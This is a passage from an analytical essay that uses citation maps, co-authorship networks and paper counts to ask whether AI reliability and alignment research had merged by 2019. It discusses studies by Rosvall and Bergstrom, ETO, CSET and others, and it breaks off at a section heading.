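A merger is also hard to tell apart from recruitment, at least early on. Both can begin with a handful of people, citations that run mostly one way, and no students yet. The later work of people who crossed between the fields would distinguish the two, but someone who crossed in 2018 had produced hardly any by the end of 2019.

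### How fields have merged elsewhere

Neuroscience is a well-documented case of a field forming out of several others. Rosvall and Bergstrom (2008), in *Mapping change in large networks*, grouped more than 7,000 journals using about 35 million citations from 1997 to 2007. They counted only citations to articles from the previous two years and excluded journals' citations to themselves. Their algorithm models a reader following citations from journal to journal, and groups journals among which the reader tends to stay.

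"Mapping Change in Large Networks" tests which changes are noise by making about 1,000 copies of each year's citation network, redrawing every citation count at random around its real value, and clustering each copy. It treats journals as securely grouped only if they stay together in at least 95% of the copies.

In 2001 the journals that would become neuroscience were split among three fields. Molecular and cell biology had 102, with 84 securely assigned there. Neurology had 80, with 75 securely assigned, and psychology had 36, with only six securely assigned. By 2003 the 102 were still grouped mainly with molecular biology, but only five were securely assigned there. In 2005 they split off and joined neurology and part of psychology in a separate field, which Rosvall and Bergstrom rank as the fifth largest in the sciences.

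In the case Rosvall and Bergstrom studied, the old grouping became unstable before the new one appeared. If reliability and alignment were merging, an early sign might be papers that no longer fell consistently into either cluster when an analyst perturbed the data. But six years may be too short a period to detect a merger. Rosvall and Bergstrom report that the integration they studied had been going on since the 1950s and came to dominate the citation structure only in the decade they examined. Separate reliability and alignment clusters in 2019 would therefore be weak evidence that no merger had begun.

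The neuroscience case also blurs the line between merging and recruitment. Three groups of journals combined to form neuroscience, but from the perspective of molecular and cell biology, which lost 102 journals and was still the largest field in the sciences, it looks like a departure. The study tracks journals, so it does not show whether the authors had started writing together.

Maps of this kind also put each journal in a single group, which can make a gradual increase in overlap look like a sudden jump. In *Mapping change in higher-order networks with multilevel and overlapping communities*, Holmgren, Edler and Rosvall (2023) extended the method to overlapping groups and used it to distinguish multidisciplinary journals from single-field ones. With overlapping groups, a paper on reward learning could belong to both the alignment and reliability literatures while the other papers in each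 stayed in their own group.

Palla, Barabási and Vicsek (2007), in *Quantifying social group evolution*, followed groups of people instead, using 142 months of condensed-matter physics preprints by over 30,000 authors. They defined a group as a chain of overlapping cliques. A clique is a set of people, say four, in which every pair has co-authored a paper, and two cliques of four overlap if they share three members.

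The method follows a group from one month to the next by pooling the links from both months and finding the groups in the pooled network. Each group from either month lies inside exactly one pooled group. If a pooled group contains several candidates, the method first matches the pair with the greatest overlap, measured as the number of members they share divided by the number of people in either group. Merging is one of six events the method identifies, along with growth, contraction, splitting, birth and death, though the main results concern how long groups last.

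When two groups of unequal size merge, this way of matching makes the smaller one appear to end. Suppose 60 alignment authors and 540 robustness authors form one group of 600. The new group's overlap with the old robustness group is 540/600, or 0.9, and its overlap with the old alignment group is 60/600, or 0.1. Robustness therefore appears to continue and alignment to disappear into it, even if the two sides now work on equal terms.

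Two of their findings bear on bridge authors. Authors who did a larger share of their collaborating outside the group were more likely to leave it. An author who writes across a boundary may therefore be leaving their group, as recruitment predicts. Small groups lasted longest when their membership hardly changed, and one survived for 52 months around the same three people, while large groups lasted by constantly replacing their members. It is therefore normal for a small group that is doing well to depend on a few people, and a deletion test on a small literature has to allow for this.

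Sun, Kaur and colleagues (2012), in *Social Dynamics of Science*, built a simulation in which fields arise when communities of authors split and merge. At each step, someone writes a paper and picks co-authors by a random walk through existing collaborators, so people tend to write again with those they know. Occasionally the simulation also picks two disciplines that share at least one author and merges them if doing so raises the network's modularity. The invented fields A and R would fall well short of this demanding standard.

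The simulated fields resembled real ones in, for example, the numbers of papers per author and authors per discipline. But Sun and colleagues tuned the simulation to three datasets, none of which contained an observed merger, so the fit shows only that splitting and merging could produce such patterns. The simulation also produced too many interdisciplinary authors, with 3.5 disciplines per author against 2.2 in the data. One paper was enough to make someone a member of a discipline, and Sun and colleagues suggest that requiring more would help. One joint paper may likewise be too little evidence to call someone a bridge author.

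They also studied real physics papers from eight American Physical Society journals, treating each journal as a community. Modularity fell before *Physical Review E* appeared in 1993, and they interpret this as physicists collaborating across established areas before there was a journal for that work. If reliability and alignment followed the same pattern, cross-field ties would have grown before the safety workshops of 2019. If the growth began only afterwards, it would be unclear whether the workshops had created the ties or just given researchers a reason to use the name.

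### When a field's authors become connected

Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, looked for the point at which a field's authors form one connected network. They collected papers from eight fields, including string theory, quantum computing and research on prions (the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease), and asked experts to vet the collections. Each field began as small groups with no co-authors in common. As the field developed, the groups joined until chains of co-authors linked most of its researchers in a single network.

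Cold fusion was the exception. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, the project report on the same research, give it 871 publications and 1,637 authors, but no such network ever formed. They also describe how collaboration thickened as fields grew, with the formula

L = c N^α,

where L is the number of co-authorship ties, N the number of authors, and c a constant for each field. If α is above 1, each author has more ties on average as the field grows. Research on cosmological inflation, the idea that the early universe expanded very fast, had α = 1.38. Doubling the number of authors therefore raised the ties per author by about 30%, since 2^0.38 is 1.30. For prion research (α = 1.12) the increase was 9%, and for cold fusion (α = 0.99) there was none.

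Bettencourt and Kaiser argue that researchers need shared concepts and techniques before they collaborate widely, and that cold fusion offered only a common goal. "AI safety" might likewise have been a common goal for reliability and alignment researchers before they shared any methods. In that case, a rising α in their combined network would be better evidence of merging than wider use of the name.

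A network can become connected without a merger. Bettencourt and Kaiser point out that the US patent records and a whole archive of scientific preprints can go through a similar transition to a connected network, although neither is a single field. They conclude that the transition is probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient. Most established fields are connected anyway. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman found that the largest connected group held around 80% to 90% of the authors in most of his databases, though the share was smaller in computer science and high-energy theory. A community can also join the main network and remain fairly closed. *The structure of segregation in co-authorship networks* (2022) sorts computer science communities into four levels of segregation and reports that the non-segregated ones tend to be near the network's core.

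*Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (Citron and Way, 2018) tested the pattern more widely. Citron and Way used an algorithm to sort 189,000 condensed-matter preprints into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts, then built a co-authorship network for each topic. Authors formed a dense connected network in 22 topics, a smaller network or one held together by thin chains in 17, and hardly any network in nine, which leaves two topics unclassified. Random sets of preprints did not show this pattern, so the networks were not just a result of collecting many papers.

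In the 22 topics, the average number of steps between two connected authors rose while separate teams were linking into chains, then fell once enough people had written papers with members of other teams. This pattern could help date a merger. If the average was still rising in the combined alignment and reliability network in 2019, the two fields had at most begun to merge.

Those results depend on treating co-authorship ties as permanent. When Citron and Way let a tie expire unless the two authors wrote together again within two or five years, some topics' networks formed much later or not at all, and one started to break up. A merger that appears only in accumulated ties could therefore consist of old collaborations that nobody has renewed.

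The year the data starts also affects the apparent growth of a network. *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations* attributes much of the early growth of its largest connected group to missing data from before 1991. The network already existed, and each new year of papers revealed more of it. A study of reliability and alignment that collects papers only from 2014 would have the same problem. Researchers would seem to come together between 2014 and 2016, whether or not they really did, unless the study also included several earlier years.

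In a 2015 study, Bettencourt and Kaiser extended their work to nine fields and examined the point at which a field becomes connected. That point came at 18 authors in research on H5N1 influenza and at 6,285 in sustainability science. From a fitted model, they infer that a field near this point resembles a string of dense teams, each linked to the next by a few people, though they acknowledge that the data close to the transition are noisy. If they are right, a new field depends on a few connecting people just when an analyst would most like to know whether it is forming.

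### Forty joint papers

Two hypothetical networks, one broad and one narrow, each contain 40 joint papers from 2019. An analyst deletes each network's five main bridge authors, along with every paper any of them wrote or co-wrote. This leaves 32 joint papers in the broad network and only six in the narrow one.

If each of the 40 papers has four authors, there are 160 places on the bylines. If 80 people filled two places each, any five of them would be on at most ten papers, and removing those five and their papers would leave at least 30. The broad network is spread about that evenly. In the narrow network, five people are on 34 of the 40 papers, an average of at least 6.8 each.

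Recruitment would explain the narrow network well. If an alignment laboratory hired five robustness researchers in 2017 and they wrote papers with their new colleagues, the analyst would count every such paper as joint, because the analyst classes researchers by their earlier work. Their former colleagues would continue working without them. The remaining six papers could be chance collaborations between the fields.

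A two-year-old merger could look like recruitment in the data, because the people who write the first joint papers will probably write most of the early ones too. If their students and co-authors then start their own joint projects, the ties will spread, but many of those projects might still have been unpublished in 2019.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of recruitments and 50% of young mergers would look as narrow as this. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability of recruitment would now be 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%, so the narrowness is only weak evidence for recruitment. A ten-year-old merger would rarely look so narrow, so the same result in a mature field would be much stronger evidence.

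Repeating the test for each year would help show whether the ties were spreading. If the number of papers left after deletion rose from none in 2017 to two in 2018 and six in 2019, they might be starting to spread. If it was six in all three years, recruitment is more likely, though with numbers this small one prolific team could account for the difference. The analyst could also delete the five main bridge authors from 2016 from the 2019 network. If most joint papers remained, the collaboration no longer depended on the people who started it. Choosing the five from the 2019 papers can't show this, because each year's busiest authors will always seem important to that year.

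Whether the 85% loss in the narrow network is unusual also depends on how much the fields rely on their leading authors in general. If deleting the five busiest alignment authors removed 70% of the papers written only by alignment researchers, the 85% loss would be only slightly unusual.

The deletion rule also affects the numbers. A gentler rule removes the author's name but keeps the paper if the remaining authors still come from both fields. For example, a paper with two robustness authors and two alignment authors would be kept after losing one robustness author. This rule always keeps at least as many papers as the harsher one, which drops the whole paper, so two studies that used different rules could get different results for the same network.

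The broad network looks like a merger, but relabelling could produce it too. The 32 remaining papers might come from robustness teams that had worked together for years and had a colleague whom the analyst counted as an alignment author because of one paper with the word in its title. Checking when each paper's co-authors first wrote together, and what they cited at the time, would settle most such cases and take about an afternoon.

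## How fast did each literature grow, and what can counts of papers show?

Reliability and alignment research both grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s, but no published study seems to give a yearly count for all four literatures. Most studies count papers on "AI safety" as a whole, and their definitions vary so much that totals for the same year can differ by a factor of more than 100. Even an accurate count for each literature would be weak evidence for or against a merger, because both fields could have grown under any of the five histories in the previous section.

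### Growth up to 2019

The count that best fits the period is in *AI safety*, by Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020). In January 2020 they searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019, with a separate query for each topic. They adjusted the queries on Scopus until about 90% of sampled results were relevant, a share they call purity, and then ran the same queries on the other two databases.

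Juric and colleagues found a marked rise in research from 2015, with explainability and interpretability contributing most of it. Adversarial robustness, value alignment and safe exploration also grew strongly, though the last two started from far fewer papers. They describe distributional shift, reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely switch an agent off) as emerging topics. But they show the yearly counts only in charts, give no growth rates, and put safe exploration among both the strongly growing topics and the emerging ones. Their study is good evidence that work on robustness and alignment was rising by 2019, but it gives little basis for judging which was rising faster.

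The queries themselves make that comparison harder, because some were much stricter than others:

| Topic | What a paper's record had to contain |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | "adversarial examples" |
| Safe exploration | "AI" and "safe exploration" |
| Value alignment | "value alignment" or "alignment problem", plus "artificial" and "ethics" |
| Interruptibility and corrigibility | "AI" and "risk", plus "interruptibility" or "corrigibility" |
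| Reward hacking | "AI", plus "reward hacking", "wireheading", "reward tampering" or "reward gaming" |

The study counted a paper as robustness research if its record contained one common phrase, but a value alignment paper needed three terms, including "ethics", so a technical paper on learning rewards from human feedback would not count if its record lacked that word. Papers on superintelligence and risk, or on "friendly AI", were counted separately under AI ethics. The study therefore splits alignment research across several topics and probably undercounts it relative to robustness.

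All the searches except the one on privacy covered every field of a record, which in Scopus includes the titles in the reference list. A medical imaging paper could match the robustness query just by citing Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's 2014 paper, which has "adversarial examples" in its title. The purity check should have limited the number of such papers, but some of the measured growth in the robustness literature may be growth in citations to that 2014 paper.

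Purity also doesn't measure how many relevant papers a query misses. If a query returns 100 papers and 90 are relevant, the database could contain ten more relevant papers or 900. Juric and colleagues left out verification entirely because they couldn't find a query with sufficiently pure and relevant results. This is plausible because the word also appears in papers on face recognition and ordinary software. The absence of verification from their charts doesn't mean its literature was small. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review gives a rough idea of its size. About 10% of the review's 383 papers offer algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments, and these papers typically approach safety as a matter of verification. That would be about 38 papers, though the review runs to 2023.

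Juric and colleagues acknowledge that the number of journals and conferences grew over the period, which would have raised the count for almost any topic. They also note that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work, which would lower the alignment count even if MIRI's researchers were doing as much as before.

### How far the totals depend on the definition

Azmi and colleagues count 2 Scopus records from 2014, 3 from 2015, 2 from 2016, 10 from 2017, 19 from 2018 and 31 from 2019. The jump in 2017 came soon after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which may have popularised the phrase "AI safety", but with numbers this small, a single workshop could have produced much of the increase. Since every record contains "AI safety" or "safe AI", the counts mainly measure use of those terms.

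At the other extreme, ETO's definition covers research that aims to make AI systems do their intended job with minimal side effects in real-world use. This includes work on adversarial inputs, distribution shift, explainability, bias, verification and alignment. It usually excludes research agendas and most work on privacy, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably not count.

ETO trained a classifier to apply this definition to a very large collection of articles. CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. The team then wrote simple rules for guessing whether an article was about safety, kept the rules that were right about at least 74% of the articles they flagged, and used them to label a larger training set. Most of the rules seem to have relied on keywords, but ETO says it also used publication year. If a rule treated later articles as more likely to be about safety,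 some of the growth ETO measured would come from the classifier.

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that about 30,000 safety articles were published between 2017 and 2022, and that annual output grew by 315% over that period. ETO's later *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates about 45,000 articles and 312% growth for 2018 to 2023. Both put safety at about 2% of AI research. Growth of 315% over five years is about 33% a year. If output had grown steadily at that rate, about 3,900 of the 30,000 articles would date from 2019.

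The narrowest count comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 forum post about three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model sorted every accepted paper from 2019 onwards into one of four classes, based on its title and abstract. It placed nine of the 2,701 papers from 2019, or 0.3%, in the AI safety class. By 2026 the share had grown about 25-fold, to 8.3%.

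| Count | What qualifies | Papers from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | A classifier judges that the article fits a broad definition | About 3,900, assuming steady growth |
| Azmi and colleagues | "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords | 31 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | A language model judges that a paper at one of three conferences is about safety | 9 |

These differences arise partly because ETO draws on far more articles, but the definition clearly accounts for much of the conference figure. The three conferences accepted dozens of papers on adversarial examples in 2019, so the language model must have put most of them in other classes, one of which covers truthfulness, reliability and explainability. The safety class has 17 subdomains, including adversarial robustness, but none for verification or safe reinforcement learning. Because the count excludes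 so much reliability research, it can't show whether that research grew alongside alignment research.

Estimates of safety's share of AI research vary just as much. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, CSET's clusters of papers contain a little over 15,000 safety papers, less than 1% of the AI papers CSET mapped. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) searched about 11,000 research documents for more than 100 safety-related terms and kept about 1,500, or 14%.

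Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's selection was much stricter. Their database search returned 2,666 papers, and following references added 117. They then excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, had results that applied only to one narrow use, or didn't include a clear need for safe AI in their stated motivation. This left 383, about one in seven. They found increasing growth from 2016, which they attribute partly to the spread of deep learning. Some of the growth could also reflect a change in what authors wrote in their introductions, since a paper on handling noisy data would be excluded if its stated aim was only better accuracy, but included if it also mentioned safety.

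Noise and outliers, a robustness problem, was the largest of the eight groups of risks in their corpus. Goal misalignment fell in a middle-sized group with other problems of control, and the smallest group contained the work on corrigibility and self-modifying agents. When reliability papers outnumber alignment papers like this, the growth rate of the total mostly reflects growth in reliability research.

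Parts of a literature can also grow at different rates. ETO now counts adversarial machine learning separately, and ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* reports 6,064 articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024, with annual output falling by 9% over the period. ETO's *AI safety* reports 11,829 such articles over the same years, with annual output rising by 66%. These figures fall almost entirely after 2019, but a single total for 2014 to 2019 could hide a similar divergence.

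### Why growth in both fields fits every history

Suppose that alignment research grew from 10 papers in 2014 to 100 in 2019, and reliability research from 100 to 1,000. Both fields grew tenfold, or about 58% a year. (The numbers are invented.)

Paper counts would look the same whether the two fields grew separately, each training its own students, or alignment recruited a few reliability researchers. If alignment had recruited five who each wrote three papers a year, they would account for 15 of the 100 alignment papers in 2019. Reliability research would lose 15 of about 1,000 papers and, growing at 58% a year, would make up the loss in under two weeks.

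A merger could also leave both counts unchanged. If 60 of the 100 alignment papers were also reliability papers, an analyst who counted them under both headings would still report 100 alignment papers and 1,000 reliability papers. Only the number of distinct papers would fall, from 1,100 to 1,040. So the useful figure is the overlap, which these studies don't usually report. Juric and colleagues ran separate queries for safe exploration and value alignment and could have checked how many papers matched both, but they published only a curve for each topic.

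Comparing the shapes of the curves doesn't help much either. Two series that rise every year will be strongly correlated whatever the reason, and the expansion of AI research was an obvious common cause of growth in both fields. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research overall more than doubled between 2017 and 2022. Safety research roughly quadrupled over the same years, so its share of the total at most doubled. A study of ties between the fields should therefore at least compare each literature's growth with that of AI research overall before looking for a special explanation.

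Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that safety researchers take up a technique about five years after it becomes popular. This lag could explain some of the shared timing. They compared the techniques in AI research as a whole with those in safety papers, using documents from 1970 to 2017. Work on knowledge representation and reasoning peaked in the mid-1980s in AI as a whole and in the early 1990s in safety papers. Research on agents became prominent in the late 1990s and peaked in safety papers in the early 2000s. The estimate is based on a few peaks in a small set of safety papers, and they acknowledge that the small sample may explain why the safety curves swing more sharply than those for AI as a whole.

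If the delay is real, the success of deep learning from 2012 onwards would have led to an increase in safety papers around 2017. Robustness researchers would have been responding to fragile image classifiers, and alignment researchers to agents that learned to play games. Both literatures would have grown at about the same time, even without contact between them.

Counts can still rule out some extreme cases. If reliability research had shrunk while alignment research grew, many researchers might have moved, or authors might have stopped using the older labels. If alignment research hadn't grown, large-scale recruitment would be hard to believe. The evidence up to 2019 fits neither case.

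### Which safety problems go with which techniques

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also counted how many papers from 2010 to 2018 mentioned each pairing of a safety problem and a family of techniques. They used AI Topics, an archive run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They sorted terms from surveys, blogs and events into 22 safety problems, and listed 14 families of techniques, such as neural networks and planning.

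Reliability and robustness was by far the most common problem, and it appeared with many different techniques. More specialised problems appeared with far fewer. Value alignment (grouped with specification) and scalable supervision (another name for scalable oversight) appeared only with reinforcement learning, and adversarial attacks appeared only with neural networks.

Two groups of researchers that share techniques have common papers to cite and skills that transfer between them. If alignment researchers worked mostly with reinforcement learning, they should have found it easier to collaborate with people in safe reinforcement learning than with people who attacked image classifiers. Alignment teams that trained agents would probably also have wanted to hire people who already knew how. But many papers that use reinforcement learning have no authors or references in common, so shared techniques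 show only where ties would have been easy to form.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found no link between safe exploration, which they grouped with side effects, and reinforcement learning, although exploration is a standard part of how reinforcement learning agents learn. They call this surprising and suggest that AI Topics may not cover the venues that publish such papers. This is plausible because the sources they classed as research include AAAI's conferences, the AI section of the preprint server arXiv, *Nature* and *New Scientist*, but neither ICML nor NeurIPS, which publish a great deal of reinforcement learning research.

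The missing link could also be due to chance. If 5% of the safety papers mentioned reinforcement learning, ten mentioned safe exploration, and the two topics were unrelated, the probability that no paper mentioned both would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. An empty cell would therefore be weak evidence that the topics are separate. An exclusive link is much less likely to arise by chance. If only three papers mentioned value alignment, the probability that all three also mentioned reinforcement learning would be 0.05^3, or about 1 in 8,000.

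The exclusive link between scalable supervision and reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because Hernández-Orallo and colleagues include sparse rewards, a reinforcement learning term, among their examples of that problem. Some papers would therefore have matched both the problem and the technique for the same reason.

Azmi and colleagues' keyword map also suggests separate subjects. It strongly links "value alignment" to "existential risk" and "superintelligence", and places "robustness" and "adversarial attacks" among technical concerns, along with "cybersecurity". But most of the papers they mapped date from after 2019. They also report that under 10% of references cross between technical and governance papers, but give no such figure for robustness and alignment.

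To test for a merger, it would be more useful to count the papers each year that mention two safety problems, such as value alignment and safe exploration, and compare that count with the number expected by chance, given the size of each topic. Suppose that in 2014 a corpus of 1,000 safety papers had 20 on value alignment and 50 on safe exploration. One paper would be expected to cover both by chance (20 × 50/1,000). If by 2019 the corpus had 5,000 papers, with 100 and 250 on the two topics, the expected number would be five. Five shared papers in 2019 would therefore be consistent with separate growth, even though the raw count had risen fivefold. Finding 25 would suggest that the topics were drawing together, although relabelling could also produce that number.

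## Where do maps based on citations and text place the four literatures?

Searching for shared topics only works if authors use the words the analyst expects. An algorithm that groups papers by citations or overall wording depends less on guessing those words, and two teams have mapped safety research this way. Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya used citations in their study for CSET and found robustness and reward learning in separate clusters. In *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected alignment research from several sources and mapped it by title and abstract. None of their five clusters corresponds to a reliability literature.

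Both maps seem to show two separate fields, but a good part of that result comes from which papers each team chose to include.

### From 42 clusters to eight

Toner and Acharya used CSET's existing map of all science. It grouped papers by direct citation, according to CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI*. In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky and colleagues (2021) count 126,915 clusters in the map.

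To find the safety research, they took keywords from three overviews of the subject. The robustness list included "adversarial example", "safe exploration" and "graceful degradation". The reward learning list included "inverse reinforcement learning", "human feedback" and "corrigibility". They left out "distributional shift" because many areas of machine learning use the term. The long list contained the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half of all papers were about AI.

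They then read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers from each cluster and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to be about safety, dropping others on subjects such as spelling correction and electronic health records. Finally, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster and discarded any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the sampled papers looked relevant. This left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

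| Area | Main content of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoor attacks | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine-learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
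| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots learning from and working with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback, demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The 40% threshold removed five clusters, all interpretability candidates, and left eight. The removed clusters scored no higher than 28% and the remaining ones no lower than 56%, so any threshold between those figures would have left the same eight.

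The last two rows have two figures each because the main text and the appendix disagree. Toner and Acharya chose their samples to give a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so sampling could explain the gap between 62% and 59%. It is unlikely to explain the gap between 81% and 56%, since the margins don't overlap. One figure may be a mistake, or Toner and Acharya may have changed their minds about what to count, since they call their decision to include learning from demonstrations (in which a robot copies what it sees a person do) borderline. The three clusters contain about 2,900 relevant papers by the main text's figures and about 2,550 by the appendix's, a difference of 12%. Both figures for the disputed cluster are well above the threshold, so the disagreement doesn't change the overall picture.

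The bigger problem with those three rows is that Toner and Acharya counted a paper as "relevant" if it involved a system that learns or infers its reward function, whatever the purpose. All three clusters belong to human-robot interaction research, and much of the work seemed to be about making robots more responsive to individual users. A paper on teaching a robot arm to set the table the way its owner likes would count as relevant, even if its authors had never heard of alignment. Toner and Acharya themselves say that reward learning may fit awkwardly under "AI safety".

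The distance between the robustness and reward learning clusters mostly separates people who attack image classifiers from people who train robots. Some alignment researchers worked on reward learning too, but these figures can't show how many.

### What a separate cluster means on a fine map

The algorithm divides science into over 100,000 clusters, so it splits even research that most people would call one field. All three robustness clusters contain papers on adversarial examples, and interpretability is spread over two clusters. One would therefore expect separate clusters for robustness and reward learning whether or not the fields were merging.

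Comparing the citations between clusters would be more informative. If the adversarial examples cluster cited the reward learning clusters nearly as often, relative to chance, as it cited the data poisoning cluster, the boundary would mean little. Toner and Acharya don't report such counts. The current version of the map does include them, and for each cluster ETO lists the clusters it cites most and those that cite it most. But ETO last redefined the clusters in 2025, so those counts reflect many more years of publication. Distances on the published map can't replace the counts either, because the software reduces thousands of dimensions to two.

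The testing and verification cluster suggests ties within reliability research, because it includes some work on adversarial examples. Research on verification and on adversarial examples had a common problem, since a proof that no small change to a photograph can alter its label is also a proof that the classifier resists a kind of attack. The cluster has only 781 papers, but it leaves out most of the older research on verifying software and hardware, which would not meet the requirement that half of a cluster's papers be about AI.

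Because the map pools all years, it shows roughly how the fields stood at the end of the period, but it can't show whether they were moving closer. Toner and Acharya's charts run to 2020, and they identified their clusters before CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021. According to CSET's *Defining Computer Vision, Natural Language Processing, and Robotics Research Clusters*, the rebuild added data and introduced a more stable clustering method. The eight original clusters no longer exist, though each has a near match in the new map.

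The publication years inside the clusters are more useful. The robustness clusters had almost no papers before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015 and grew quickly from around 2017. Papers in the reward learning clusters were already appearing steadily in the early 2010s, and their number grew less sharply afterwards. The most cited works on reward learning are also older: a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstration, a 2004 paper on inverse reinforcement learning by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, and Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper. The two most cited robustness papers date from 2014 and 2015. Robustness in this deep-learning sense and reward learning therefore started separately, but these dates don't show whether they joined later.

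### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* among the futurists

Toner and Acharya also noticed a ninth cluster while exploring, which they left out of the eight. It has 1,268 papers, and its most cited work by far is Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which forecast that machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence within a few decades. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* comes second, followed by Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The rest covers philosophy of intelligence, public attitudes to AI, futurism and a small amount of technical safety research. Toner and Acharya judged about 41% of the cluster, or some 520 papers, to be relevant.

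This cluster is an unexpected place for a paper that describes reward hacking and unsafe exploration to machine-learning researchers. If alignment research had grown out of safety engineering, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's account suggests, the paper would probably be close to robustness or reinforcement learning. Its placement better fits Roytburg and Miller's history, in which the ideas came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky and reached engineers through this paper.

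The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the algorithm has to put every paper in exactly one cluster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 papers on the map cite *Concrete Problems*, of which 120 are in the futures cluster, 100 in the adversarial examples cluster, 90 in a cluster on deep reinforcement learning and 90 scattered elsewhere. The paper would probably go to the futures cluster, although 70% of the papers citing it were somewhere else. Its own reference list leans towards machine learning and would favour a different cluster, but a widely cited paper eventually has far more incoming links than references. The placement therefore mostly reflects which cluster cited the paper most, and a paper that connected several fields would be especially hard to place.

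The cluster is also less of a community than it appears from its list of famous books. Toner and Acharya think many papers cite *Mind Children* only for Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are harder for computers than abstract reasoning. Papers that cite it for that reason have little else in common.

The ninth cluster missed the main list because fewer than half of its papers were about AI, though at 41% it would have narrowly passed on relevance. Requiring a majority of AI papers was a sensible way to remove clusters on subjects such as hospital records, but it works against alignment research. The more alignment papers cited philosophy, the more likely they were to fall in a cluster that was mostly not about AI and so be left out. CSET's 15,197 papers therefore include the alignment research that looked most like robotics but omit much of the work that looked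 most like philosophy. Comparing the fields using the eight clusters means comparing robustness with only part of alignment.

### The missing cluster for safe reinforcement learning

None of the 13 shortlisted clusters was about safe reinforcement learning, although "safe exploration" was one of the keywords. If a safe reinforcement learning cluster had reached the long list of 42, Toner and Acharya would surely have recognised it as safety research from its papers' titles. So either there was no such cluster, or too few of its papers used the keywords.

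A paper on constrained Markov decision processes may well never mention "safe exploration", and the keyword list had no entry for "safe reinforcement learning". Papers on safe reinforcement learning may also have been scattered among larger clusters on ordinary reinforcement learning. If a cluster of 4,000 reinforcement learning papers included 150 on safety, at most 3.75% of the cluster would count toward the 5% threshold, even if all 150 used the keyword. Toner and Acharya similarly warn that some reward learning work might be in a cluster that is mainly about deep reinforcement learning.

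In that case, safe reinforcement learning papers would have cited other reinforcement learning research more than one another, much as papers on a technique for faster training would. The absence might then mean that the map shows safe reinforcement learning as part of its parent field, tied to neither robustness nor alignment. This is a guess, and checking it would require searching the map for the safe reinforcement learning papers.

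Toner and Acharya fairly describe their study as "an initial, exploratory look" and warn that its eight clusters contain unrelated papers and miss many relevant ones. The study gives good evidence that research on adversarial examples had formed a large, cohesive literature of its own by 2020, but much weaker evidence about which other research it was separate from.

### A map made from titles and abstracts

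Kirchner and colleagues gathered what they considered alignment research and looked for divisions within it, rather than locating safety research on a map of all research. They analysed their two largest sources, arXiv and the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post their work.

The team fed each article's title and abstract to SPECTER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI that turns a paper into a list of numbers, with similar papers getting similar lists. SPECTER's developers trained it on citations to place a paper nearer to the works it cites than to others, so the map partly reflects citations, though indirectly. The team then reduced the lists to two dimensions for display.

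To divide the articles, the team used k-means. This method starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each article to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its articles, and repeats until little changes. They chose five clusters because adding more improved the fit only slightly. Looking at sample articles and at who had written the most in each cluster, they suggested these descriptions:

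- agent alignment, about systems that act in an environment, which developers usually train by reinforcement learning;
- alignment foundations, which tries to clear up the basic concepts;
- tool alignment, about systems that turn an input into an output, such as large language models;
- AI governance, about how societies should handle the arrival of advanced AI;
- value alignment, about learning human preferences and stopping systems from acting against them.

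Of the five clusters, agent alignment is the closest to safe reinforcement learning, and a paper on robustness to unusual inputs might have gone into tool alignment. No cluster corresponds to verification, but with only five clusters for the whole collection, a few dozen verification papers were very unlikely to get their own. K-means also returns as many clusters as the analyst asks for, even if there are no clear boundaries between the articles, and the team described the forum posts and preprints as a continuum.

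Their most relevant finding is that alignment foundations, which contains most of the field's seminal work, is largely disconnected on the map from agent and tool alignment. They also found that a comparatively small number of people wrote most of it. This older, more theoretical part of alignment research seems to have had few ties even to applied alignment research, so it probably had even fewer to reliability research.

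Some of that gap may come from the format of the sources. Most of the foundations articles were forum posts, while preprints have abstracts written in a standard academic style, and the team acknowledged that this difference biases the positions. The gap also shrank when they later added more preprints, some of which landed between foundations and agent alignment, so it is weak evidence of a division in the research.

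### Why the number of preprints seemed to fall

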